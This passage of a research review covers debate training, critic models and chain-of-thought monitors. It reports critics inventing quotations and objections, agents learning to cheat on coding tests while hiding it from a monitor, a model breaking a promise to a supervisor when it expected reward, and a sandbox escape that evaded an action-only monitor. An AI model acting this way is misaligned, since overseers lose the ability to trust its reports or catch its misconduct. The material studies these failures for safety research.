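A second example shows why the method might work far beyond the judge's ability. Suppose a model states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge cannot count them, but it can ask the model for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half's count must be wrong too, and the opponent points to it. After about 30 halvings, a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge therefore accepts an honest count whatever the opponent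 challenges, and always rejects a false one if the opponent is competent.

Lying gains the opponent nothing here, because the debate ends in a fact the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result: with ideal players, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory. They present it as an analogy, since real models and judges are far from ideal.

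Kenton and colleagues use a shorter form, with one solution and usually one critique. In a post about their study, they compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. After training, developers keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic, so a critic that lies can still serve its purpose if the solver learns to give correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will eventually find its flaws, so they add the critic as an opponent that adapts.

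### Training a solver with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The same model played both solver and critic, under different instructions. The judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

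The judge read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The solver and critic each had reasoning that neither the judge nor the other player could see. The researchers knew the correct answers but hid them from the training process, except in a comparison run that rewarded the solver directly for being right.

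| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, a small gain of two percentage points. Accuracy also stayed close to its peak with a critic but later fell without one. This stability matters more than the size of the gain, because a developer who has no correct answers to compare with cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

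The researchers measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Accuracy would be misleading, since a judge that approves every answer is right 70% of the time if 70% of the answers are correct. The coefficient declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

The solver without a critic learned some crude tricks. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or an opponent, and later almost all of them did. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. One problem concerned a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and by lunch the eighth has been typed. The question was how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The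 solver noted that any of the first seven letters might remain and answered 2⁷, or 128. It overlooked that the ninth letter might already have been typed, or might arrive after some of the remaining letters had been typed. Each set of k remaining letters allows k + 2 orders, which gives 704 in total. The judge repeated the solver's reasoning and approved it.

Debate training also used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the solver to write solutions. Part of the benefit may therefore come from gentler training, and a solver-only run at the same learning rate would help separate this from the effect of debate. The reported 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak is too high, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison pools three runs without a critic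 and four with one, and includes only one run with correct answers.

The inspection game predicts that two models adapting to each other may cycle. Kenton and colleagues looked for this by pairing solvers and critics from neighbouring stages of training. Both improved at first, then levelled off about 40% of the way through, with no clear cycles.

### What happened to the critic's reports

The critic's standard instructions called it an "Honest Broker" with a primary duty to the truth. They told it to report a single decisive error if the solution was wrong, and to confirm the solution if it was right. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

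Kenton and colleagues also tried telling the critic to argue against every solution. This critic ended up behaving the same way as the one told to be honest, so the reward had overridden the honesty instruction.

Some of the late criticism was good. In one problem, the solver had to minimise an expression and assumed a certain extreme value was attainable. The critic pointed out, in fewer than 100 words, that at this value an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution. The judge correctly rejected the answer.

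At other times the critic complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. These complaints rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but the critic's reward was its share of the votes. Winning two votes therefore earned it 0.25, while a concession earned nothing even when the judge accepted it in all eight.

In early experiments without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. According to the researchers' post, the solver's accuracy then collapsed. They fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising any excess. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the solver's accuracy remained stable. However, a short limit prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error properly, which is a problem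 when the judge needs the explanation.

In OpenAI's earlier *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. Its reward came from a model of how human contractors rated critiques. Most of the training data contained bugs that contractors had planted. The critic caught more bugs than contractors working alone, but it also invented more. Longer critiques were more complete but more likely to contain false or trivial complaints. Contractors who worked with the critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic alone. The models are now only of historical interest, but the results show that a critic can invent faults even when its reward is based on human ratings of the criticism itself.

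The worst distortion in Kenton and colleagues' study came when the researchers weakened the judge. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems on its own. The critic then mainly bluffed. It regularly invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and this easily swayed the judge. A judge can easily expose an invented quotation by comparing it with the solution, so that tactic worked only because this judge did so little checking.

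Giving the solver a rebuttal made the weakened judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy nearly to the level reached with the standard judge, a critic and no rebuttal. In its rebuttals, the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations rather than relying only on honest argument. With the standard judge, early experiments found no benefit from a rebuttal.

### How accuracy can rise while criticism gets worse

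The solver learns from differences in reward. If correct answers receive higher rewards than wrong ones, training makes correct answers more common, even if the judge treats both too harshly. The following figures are hypothetical:

| | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Difference | Judge's errors if 70% of answers are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic, late in training | 95% | 85% | 10 points | 29% |
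| Critic with a word limit | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 34% |
| Critic without a word limit | 2% | 1% | 1 point | 69% |

In the second row, the critic persuades the judge to reject many correct answers, so the judge makes more mistakes than it did alone. But a correct answer earns 0.4 more than a wrong one, compared with 0.1 before, so the solver has a stronger incentive to answer correctly. In the last row, the judge rejects almost every answer, so the solver has little to learn from. This would explain why accuracy collapsed when critiques had no word limit.

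The judge in Kenton and colleagues' main runs stayed more reliable than the second row implies. Concurrent work by Wells and others, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, matches that row more closely. Wells and others trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as solver and critic in a similar mathematics debate. The critic learned to mislead the judge with harsh and spurious criticism, and correct solutions lost more and more often, particularly with the weaker judge. The solver's accuracy continued to improve even so.

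In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give a convincing wrong answer and, in some runs with the weakened judge, also told the critic to mislead the judge. Training overcame the solver's instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win, but the critic kept inventing errors because this still earned it votes. Peak accuracy was about the same as in debate with ordinary instructions, but the judge's verdicts were less reliable. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a model that has learned to mislead might be harder to correct than one that was only told to.

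The argument that the critic can be allowed to lie holds only if its reports are discarded. In recursive reward modelling, a person relies on the helper's criticism to understand the work, and a company might want to use a monitor's flags after training. A critic that objects to everything gives neither of them any information about which work is faulty. Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers could sometimes run the full debate after training to catch undesirable behaviour, and the critic's false alarms would matter then.

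Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a subtler problem in which a debater can choose among the many arguments for a correct verdict to convey something about an unrelated matter. In their mathematical model, small biases that do not change who wins can add up over many rounds. Measuring the judge's accuracy would not reveal this influence.

### Being right and being believed

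Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the critic could do better if its reward depended on the correct answers. They froze the solver and trained only the critic, using two reward schemes. The first rewarded the critic for correctly stating whether the solution was right. The second rewarded it when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict after reading its argument.

| Reward scheme | What earns the critic a reward on a correct solution | What earns it a reward on a wrong solution | Training needs correct answers |
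|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge rejects it | The judge rejects it | No |
| Being right | The critic calls it correct | The critic calls it wrong | Yes |
| Convincing the judge of the truth | The judge approves it | The judge rejects it | Yes |

The critic learned to classify solutions well when it was rewarded for being right, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from, or that the judge may have been too hard to persuade.

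A judge that rarely changes its verdict weakens the connection between the critic's work and its reward. Suppose the judge would reach the same verdict in four cases out of five whatever the critic wrote. Being right then changes the critic's average reward by at most 0.2, compared with 1 when the critic's own assessment decides the reward. Random variation in the votes can hide much of this smaller difference. The task is also harder when a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, because the critic then has to persuade the judge to approve an answer whose derivation contains an error.

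This contrast is evidence of incentive leakage. The model could tell right solutions from wrong ones and reported the difference when rewarded for doing so, but under the debate reward it objected to almost everything. Inability alone therefore cannot explain the false objections, although the solvers in the two experiments were not identical.

Rewarding the critic for being right only partly solves the problem. It requires known correct answers, which are missing for the tasks that debate is meant to help with. It also rewards the critic's conclusion but not its explanation, a problem that Shao and colleagues fixed with their meta-verifier.

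### When an untrained critic helps

Several studies add a critic that is not trained to persuade anyone, so they show what a critic contributes before its reward can distort its reports. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired five strong models with weaker judges on 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution. For comparison, the judge received only the solver's defence of its own answer.

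With three of the five pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It also cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 points. With the other two pairs, the critic made no clear difference because it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The judge also had to check the criticism for itself, and in the three successful pairs it nearly always did. In one of the other pairs, the judge did its own check in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one, because it summarised the dispute instead. This is not incentive leakage, since no reward had changed. But it is a poor starting point for training, because a critic rewarded for persuasion would quickly benefit from a judge that accepts its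 claims without checking them.

Elasky and colleagues found that their critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers, and rarely by inventing objections to correct ones. Kenton and colleagues' critic shifted toward the opposite error during training. Testing an untrained critic can therefore show whether it can give useful criticism, but not how it will behave once it is rewarded for persuasion.

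A human judge might be harder to exploit than a small model, or might have different weaknesses. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It started low partly by design, because about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic. When a single model argued for one statement, people did not improve. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. No debater had trained against these judges, so the study does not show whether people would resist a critic that had practised on them.

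### A word game with deliberately flawed overseers

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* tests which of an overseer's weaknesses a critic can make up for. In its simplified version of the word game Codenames, a small language model gives a clue that should match as many as possible of six good words and none of four bad ones. A fixed program then picks words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it hits a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it picked.

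The overseer is a short program that estimates this score and rewards the clue-giver accordingly. The researchers built flaws into it. A negligent overseer ignores two of the four bad words. A biased one counts all four but halves the similarity of two of them, so it underestimates their danger.

In the version with a critic, the clue-giver names the good words it is aiming for. A second model, trained alongside it, then claims that the program will pick a particular bad word before one of those targets. The overseer only has to check up to three such claims. To make the test harder, the researchers also ran versions with an extra incentive to fool the overseer, which rewarded the clue-giver when the flawed overseer's score was higher than a flawless one's. The table shows the true score after training:

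| Method | Negligent overseer | Negligent, with incentive to fool it | Biased overseer | Biased, with incentive to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 2.78 | 1.73 | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Clue-giver names its targets | 2.70 | 2.35 | 2.76 | 2.38 |
| Critic also objects | 2.95 | 2.87 | 2.60 | 2.40 |

The negligent overseer was easy to fool on its own. It still estimated a score of 4.00 when the true score had fallen to 1.73. The critic removed almost all of this weakness by searching for the dangerous words that the overseer ignored. The critic could not correct the biased overseer in the same way, because an overseer that underestimates how bad a word is will also reject a true claim about that word.

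The critic also reduced the overseer's work, from an average of about nine comparisons per clue to just over two. But it required a second model and more training, and when the overseer made no mistakes, the clue-giver scored higher without a critic (3.29) than with one (2.95).

This game leaves out the distortion that Kenton and colleagues found. According to a comment on the study, the critic's best objection is always the bad word closest to the clue, which also determines the true score. A critique therefore cannot be too persuasive, at least when the overseer compares words correctly. The game provides evidence that critics can compensate for an overseer's inattention, but little evidence about critics whose false claims are hard to check.

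### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that the problems differed in difficulty. Kenton and colleagues note that the model used by Wells and others could already solve most of the easier problems in that study, and that its judge was already accurate. Wells and others made room for improvement by limiting the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and did not need this limit. The share of wrong answers may also affect the critic's incentive. A critic that objects only to wrong solutions can win up to 30% of its debates if 30% of solutions are wrong, but at most 5% if 5% are wrong. In the second case, almost all its remaining opportunities to win come from attacking correct work.

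The order of speaking also differs. A critic that has seen the solution can tailor its attack, while the solver has to prepare for any attack in advance. In one version of the experiment by Wells and others, the critic also spoke last. It learned to agree with the solution at first and condemn it in its final message, when the solver could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues let the solver speak last when they added a rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but their models had not learned to bluff, so there may have been little to rebut.

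It is less clear whether the critic needs a reward for persuasion at all. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. On ten programming problems, selecting solutions this way made them less accurate when the judge had no critic, and adding an ordinary critic prevented this. Selecting the most persuasive critiques brought no further detectable improvement. If the same holds in training, developers could get most of the benefit without giving the critic a reason to distort its reports.

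Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where a solver trained with a frozen critic did about as well as one with no critic, or worse. A possible explanation is that training lets a solver learn a trick on one problem and use it on the next, while selecting the best of ten or twenty solutions does not change the model. A frozen critic also gives a solver in training another fixed set of weaknesses to find. Arcadia Alignment's sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from better critics.

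Finally, all the training experiments used problems with definite answers, and Kenton and colleagues scored only the final answer. A critic that attacks a wrong number has an advantage over one that attacks a right number, because a careful judge can repeat the calculation. Judges may have no such way to check an objection to a research plan or a safety assessment, and Kenton and colleagues expect them to find it much harder in those cases to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

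## Experiments that use a monitor's score as a training reward

In debate training, the judge reads a critic's objections along with the answer. Many developers use a simpler arrangement, in which a monitor reads what an AI agent did, or the reasoning it wrote beforehand, and flags anything suspicious. If they add the monitor's verdict to the agent's reward, training favours whatever lowers the number of flags. The agent may behave better, or it may only change the reasoning it writes.

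### What a monitor's score measures

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) work out how much a monitor can learn from this text. The model writes reasoning Z in response to a prompt X, then produces an output O based on both. The output may have a property Y, such as cheating on a test. The monitor reads X and Z and predicts whether the output has Y, so its score is a prediction based on text that the model itself wrote.

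Let δ be the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

Here I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information, or how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the prompt. If it is zero, the reasoning can't help even a perfect monitor.

Reasoning can reveal a lot about the output without revealing whether the agent is cheating. For example, it might show which variable names a program will use but not whether the program solves the problem. A real monitor also makes mistakes. It may predict the wrong output from the reasoning, or predict the right one but fail to recognise it as cheating. Using a copy of the agent as the monitor would avoid the first mistake, but copies are also the models most likely to coordinate on a lie.

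A monitor's detection rate applies to a specific agent at one point in training. If the agent starts to write different reasoning, the rate can change even though the monitor stays the same.

### Why optimising the score can break its link with conduct

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 solutions to coding tasks, of which 600 are honest and 400 cheat. The agent mentions the cheating in its reasoning for 380 of the cheating solutions, and the monitor flags 95% of these. The monitor flags only 5% of the other 20 and never flags honest work. All the cheating solutions pass the tests, but only half of the honest ones do.

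The agent receives a reward when a solution passes the tests and isn't flagged. Assume that after each round of training, the agent produces the same mix of solutions that earned a reward in the previous round.

| Rounds of training | Solutions that cheat | Cheating solutions flagged | All solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 91% | 36% |
| 1 | 11% | 50% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 11% | 10% | 1.1% |
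| 3 | 19% | 5% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |

The first round removes almost three quarters of the cheating. But more and more of the remaining cheating is the kind the monitor misses, which spreads because it earns a reward more often than honest work. Judging by the flag rate, cheating has almost disappeared after four rounds, but 30% of solutions still involve it. On easier tasks, where all honest solutions pass the tests, cheating would keep falling, to under 3% after four rounds, though the monitor would still miss nearly all of it.

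In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) observed this kind of selection in models trained against AI judges. Before training, they multiplied how often the model produced each type of worthless answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs in which a model exploited its judge, the type with the highest product spread first. This happened only on hard problems, where correct answers rarely earned a reward.

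### OpenAI's experiments with coding agents

In March 2025, OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025), a study of monitors that read an agent's reasoning. The researchers first used GPT-4o to monitor a much more capable reasoning model without letting the monitor affect the reward. The model was training on coding tasks and earned a reward for passing all the tests.

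During training, the agent discovered two ways of cheating that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped tests. Both left recognisable text in the code, so a text search could find the cases afterwards and provide ground truth.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both types together | Flags that matched either type |
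|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The last column understates the monitor's precision, because the monitor checked for any kind of misconduct and some of its other flags were also right. It flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them. These results support a central hope of layered oversight, that a weaker model can check a stronger one. But they cover only two widespread tricks, and nobody knows how many others the monitor missed.

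The second experiment used a less advanced agent, so its results are not a continuation of the figures above. The agent could edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. GPT-4o was again the monitor, but this time it read only the agent's reasoning.

When the reward depended only on the tests, the agent cheated more and more, and halfway through training the monitor caught almost every case. In another run, the agent earned the reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor did not flag it. This agent produced more honest solutions and cheated less than the first, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cases that the monitor caught fell to near zero. A developer without the original tests for comparison would have seen a capable agent that the monitor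 rarely flagged.

Baker and colleagues also used the monitor as a filter, letting each agent make up to 32 attempts until the monitor accepted one. Early in training, the agent rewarded for avoiding flags did better: its accepted attempts included more honest solutions and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among accepted attempts began to rise quickly for this agent but stayed low for the agent without that reward. The filter's drawback was that, midway through training, the agent without the reward often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

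A developer could keep the early benefit by stopping in time, but would need ground truth to know when to stop. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be safer to leave the reasoning out of the reward and accept a "monitorability tax", meaning worse performance or higher running costs.

The experiment made evasion easy by hiding the agent's actions from the monitor. A monitor that could see the edited tests would have had direct evidence of the cheating. Baker and colleagues also point out that more complicated cheating may be hard without explicit reasoning, although they expect this protection to weaken as models improve.

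Rewards can also influence reasoning less directly. During the first experiment, OpenAI used the monitor's flags to find and fix flaws in its training tasks. The agent could still earn rewards by exploiting flaws that the monitor missed. Baker and colleagues found no evidence that this had made the reasoning less informative. They list other possible sources of pressure, including penalties for long reasoning and the preferences of users who choose between answers shown with summaries of the reasoning.

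### When the task reward alone is enough

Anwar and colleagues tested whether a monitor loses accuracy even when its verdict has no effect on the reward. They trained agents with 7 billion parameters on three kinds of task, each with a deliberate flaw in the reward:

- In programming, the reward checked two tests that the agent could see, while a third, hidden test showed whether the program worked more generally.
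- In mathematics, the reward accepted the correct answer but also any negative number.
- In formal translation, the agent rewrote a mathematical statement in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The reward checked only that the result was valid Lean, so an empty statement could pass.

With the task reward alone, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply in mathematics and formal translation. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor lowered its accuracy further in all three environments. In programming, the agent cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 steps, then went back to cheating without being detected. In the other two environments, cheating still increased, but more slowly than under the task reward alone.

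The losses under the task reward alone are not incentive leakage, because no reward depended on what the monitor reported. The likely reason for them, which Anwar and colleagues give in a later paper, is that training shapes the reasoning to help produce a rewarded output and need not preserve details that only a monitor would use. A developer who keeps the monitor's score out of the reward therefore avoids the additional loss but may still have a less accurate monitor.

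As a remedy, Anwar and colleagues added a third term to the reward, which ties the reasoning to the output. The agent makes 16 attempts at each prompt. For every output, the researchers compute

ln(probability of the output given its own reasoning) − ln(average probability of the output given each of the 16 pieces of reasoning)

and divide the result by the length of the output. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other 15. The average is about 0.097, and the difference is 2.1. If the output were equally likely after all 16, the difference would be zero, because the reasoning would reveal nothing specific about what followed. The calculation doesn't require anyone to label cheating or to decide in advance what a monitor should look for.

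With this term, the monitor's accuracy stayed high in programming and mathematics even though the agent still earned a reward for satisfying the monitor. The result was less clear in formal translation. The agent stopped cheating in programming, never started in mathematics, and still cheated in formal translation, though less. In programming and mathematics, the monitor ended up about as accurate as when the agent earned a reward for each of the monitor's correct verdicts, a method that requires known answers.

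A separate model also rated, from 0 to 4, how completely the reasoning accounted for the final answer:

| Reward | Programming | Mathematics | Formal translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and link between reasoning and output | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

In programming and mathematics, the monitor reward raised this rating but lowered the monitor's accuracy. The same model rated all the reasoning as very easy to follow (3.9 or higher). A developer who judged the reasoning by its completeness and clarity would have concluded that the monitor reward was helping.

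The new term also has a weakness, because it rewards any link between reasoning and output, even when the reasoning only states the answer in advance without giving reasons. When Anwar and colleagues explained the measurement and its loopholes to a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, it openly tried to exploit the loopholes in 1.1% of cases. This rate is low, but the test lasted only 500 training steps.

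### Restoring the signal after training

If training has already made the reasoning uninformative, further training can make it partly informative again. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started with an agent that had learned to cheat undetected in the programming environment. They then trained it on the link between reasoning and output, without any reward for the task or for the monitor's verdict.

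This version focuses on the attempts whose reasoning is least informative. It also limits how much the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning can change, which makes it harder for the reasoning to take on a meaning that a monitor cannot read.

| Agent | Solutions that cheat | Correct solutions | Cheating caught | False alarms on other solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
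| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Without the limit on changes | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer reasoning only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

With the full method, the number of solutions per 1,000 that cheat without being flagged falls from about 850 to about 170. Most of this drop comes from the agent cheating less, since even at the old detection rate the monitor would have missed only about 260. The monitor still misses more than 60% of the remaining cheating. The reward for longer reasoning produced text of almost the same length but raised detection only to 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain in detection.

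The method worked better on a model that concealed product defects from customers. Its concealment had become harder to detect after researchers trained it on documents that described a monitor and a threat to shut the model down, although no reward had ever depended on its reasoning. Further training reduced false denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect, and the share of false denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

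In a third test, earlier training had shortened a model's reasoning and removed useful detail. The method recovered 56% of the lost quality on science questions but only 24% on competition mathematics. The abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the loss therefore overstates some of the results. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

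### Judges trained on another judge's grades

Developers can apply the same kind of pressure one layer up, by training a judge on a second judge's grades. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) did this with a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in three roles. The actor answers prompts, the judge scores the answers, and the meta-judge compares the judge's verdicts. Each of the first two rounds of training had three steps, and the last two rounds left out the third:

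1. The actor wrote seven answers to each prompt.
2. The judge scored every answer 11 times on a scale up to 5. Training then made answers with high average scores more likely and those with low averages less likely.
3. For the answer whose scores varied most, the meta-judge compared the verdicts in pairs and chose the more accurate one each time. Training favoured the verdict with the best record over the one with the worst.

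After four rounds, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat answers, had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. Without the meta-judge, it reached 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark, the score rose from 20.6% to 29.1%, or to 27.3% without the meta-judge. GPT-4 decided the winners on both benchmarks, so these gains also depend on an AI judge's verdicts.

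Whether the judge itself improved is less clear. On pairs of answers chosen by GPT-4, it agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time after four rounds, compared with 53.0% without the meta-judge. On pairs that each judge chose for itself, the final figures were almost identical, at 64.5% and 64.4%. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last.

The meta-judge's biases grew quickly:

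| Meta-judge's choice | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the verdict with the higher score | 63% | 98% |
| Prefers the first verdict when both give the same score | 48% | 88% |

By the second round, one could predict almost all the meta-judge's choices between unequal scores without reading the answer. Training on these choices made the judge more generous. The average score it gave to the original model's answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7. This comes close to measuring incentive leakage directly, because the scores rose while the quality of the answers stayed the same. The measurement is imperfect because the model acting as judge was also learning to write better answers, which could have affected its scoring.

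The score inflation did not reward the actor directly, because training compared answers to the same prompt. But as more scores approached 5, they distinguished less between good and bad answers. The judge stopped improving after the second round, which the researchers attribute partly to the meta-judge's preference for the verdict shown first. This bias persisted even though they showed each pair in both orders and gave less weight to wins in the favoured position.

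The judge and the meta-judge also favoured longer text. To correct for this, the researchers chose the shortest of the top-scoring answers as the preferred one and discarded comparisons whose winning verdict was too long.

Shao and colleagues' later proof checker was less exposed to score inflation because its verifier was also rewarded for matching experts' scores. A verifier that gave every proof a high score would have lost reward on the faulty ones, however the meta-verifier scored it.

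### Models that increasingly side with their grader

In all these experiments, repeated rewards during training changed the model's reports. A model might also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is difficult to observe because a reward-seeking model behaves like one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

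To test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or those of OpenAI's leadership, the researchers changed what it believed those preferences were. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and the leadership wants single ones. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy then uses double marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference. Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

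To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, the user or the company's leadership. It usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four test environments.

They then examined four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more strongly at later stages, whether against users, the leadership or the law. Its choices between the other parties changed little. The increase was clear in two of the four main environments and weaker or mixed in the others.

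The effect extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish the job only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

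The later model's honesty depended much more on what it believed about the grader than the earlier model's did. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the earlier model.

An overseer trained on a higher layer's grades could develop the same tendency and report whatever it expected that layer to reward. If the higher layer gave higher grades to reports with few alarms, the overseers considered so far would have to learn this through many rewarded reports, but a reward-seeking overseer could start to withhold alarms as soon as it read about the grading pattern. Tests would not distinguish this overseer from an honest one if the grader rewarded what the principal wanted during testing.

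Extending these findings from coding agents to overseers is still an inference. Højmark and colleagues measured how models write code and complete tasks, not how they judge other models' work, and they limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Their definition of a grader includes a monitor used after training, but the invented documents described a grader of code. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that released models receive. The tendency also varies in strength between models. Training that encouraged reward hacking increased the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

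### How far monitoring depends on these signals in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one advanced AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. These experiments therefore study signals that are already in everyday use.

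AISI's summary of an earlier report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), lists a model's internal activity and the messages agents send one another as further sources of evidence. It concludes that current methods largely work but depend on properties that may not last, and that newer methods are not yet mature enough to replace them. The report draws on 25 expert interviews and identifies more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

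One example is AISI's test of a monitor that reads only actions, which the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) describes in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. In the least protected version, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The Mythos model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. It still refused in 64% of all episodes, so about 16% of episodes ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

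The researchers had asked for these escapes, so the result concerns capability, not incentive leakage. But if monitors that read only actions become less effective, developers have more reason to rely on written reasoning. Baker and colleagues' monitor already caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions, but training can make that reasoning uninformative.

Models also need to write down less of their reasoning. According to the same news report, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The previous limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although this is hard for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words.

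OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links these changes to ordinary development. Better base models and some architecture changes make models better at reasoning without writing out the steps, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what it writes. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how well a monitor would do, but OpenAI expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

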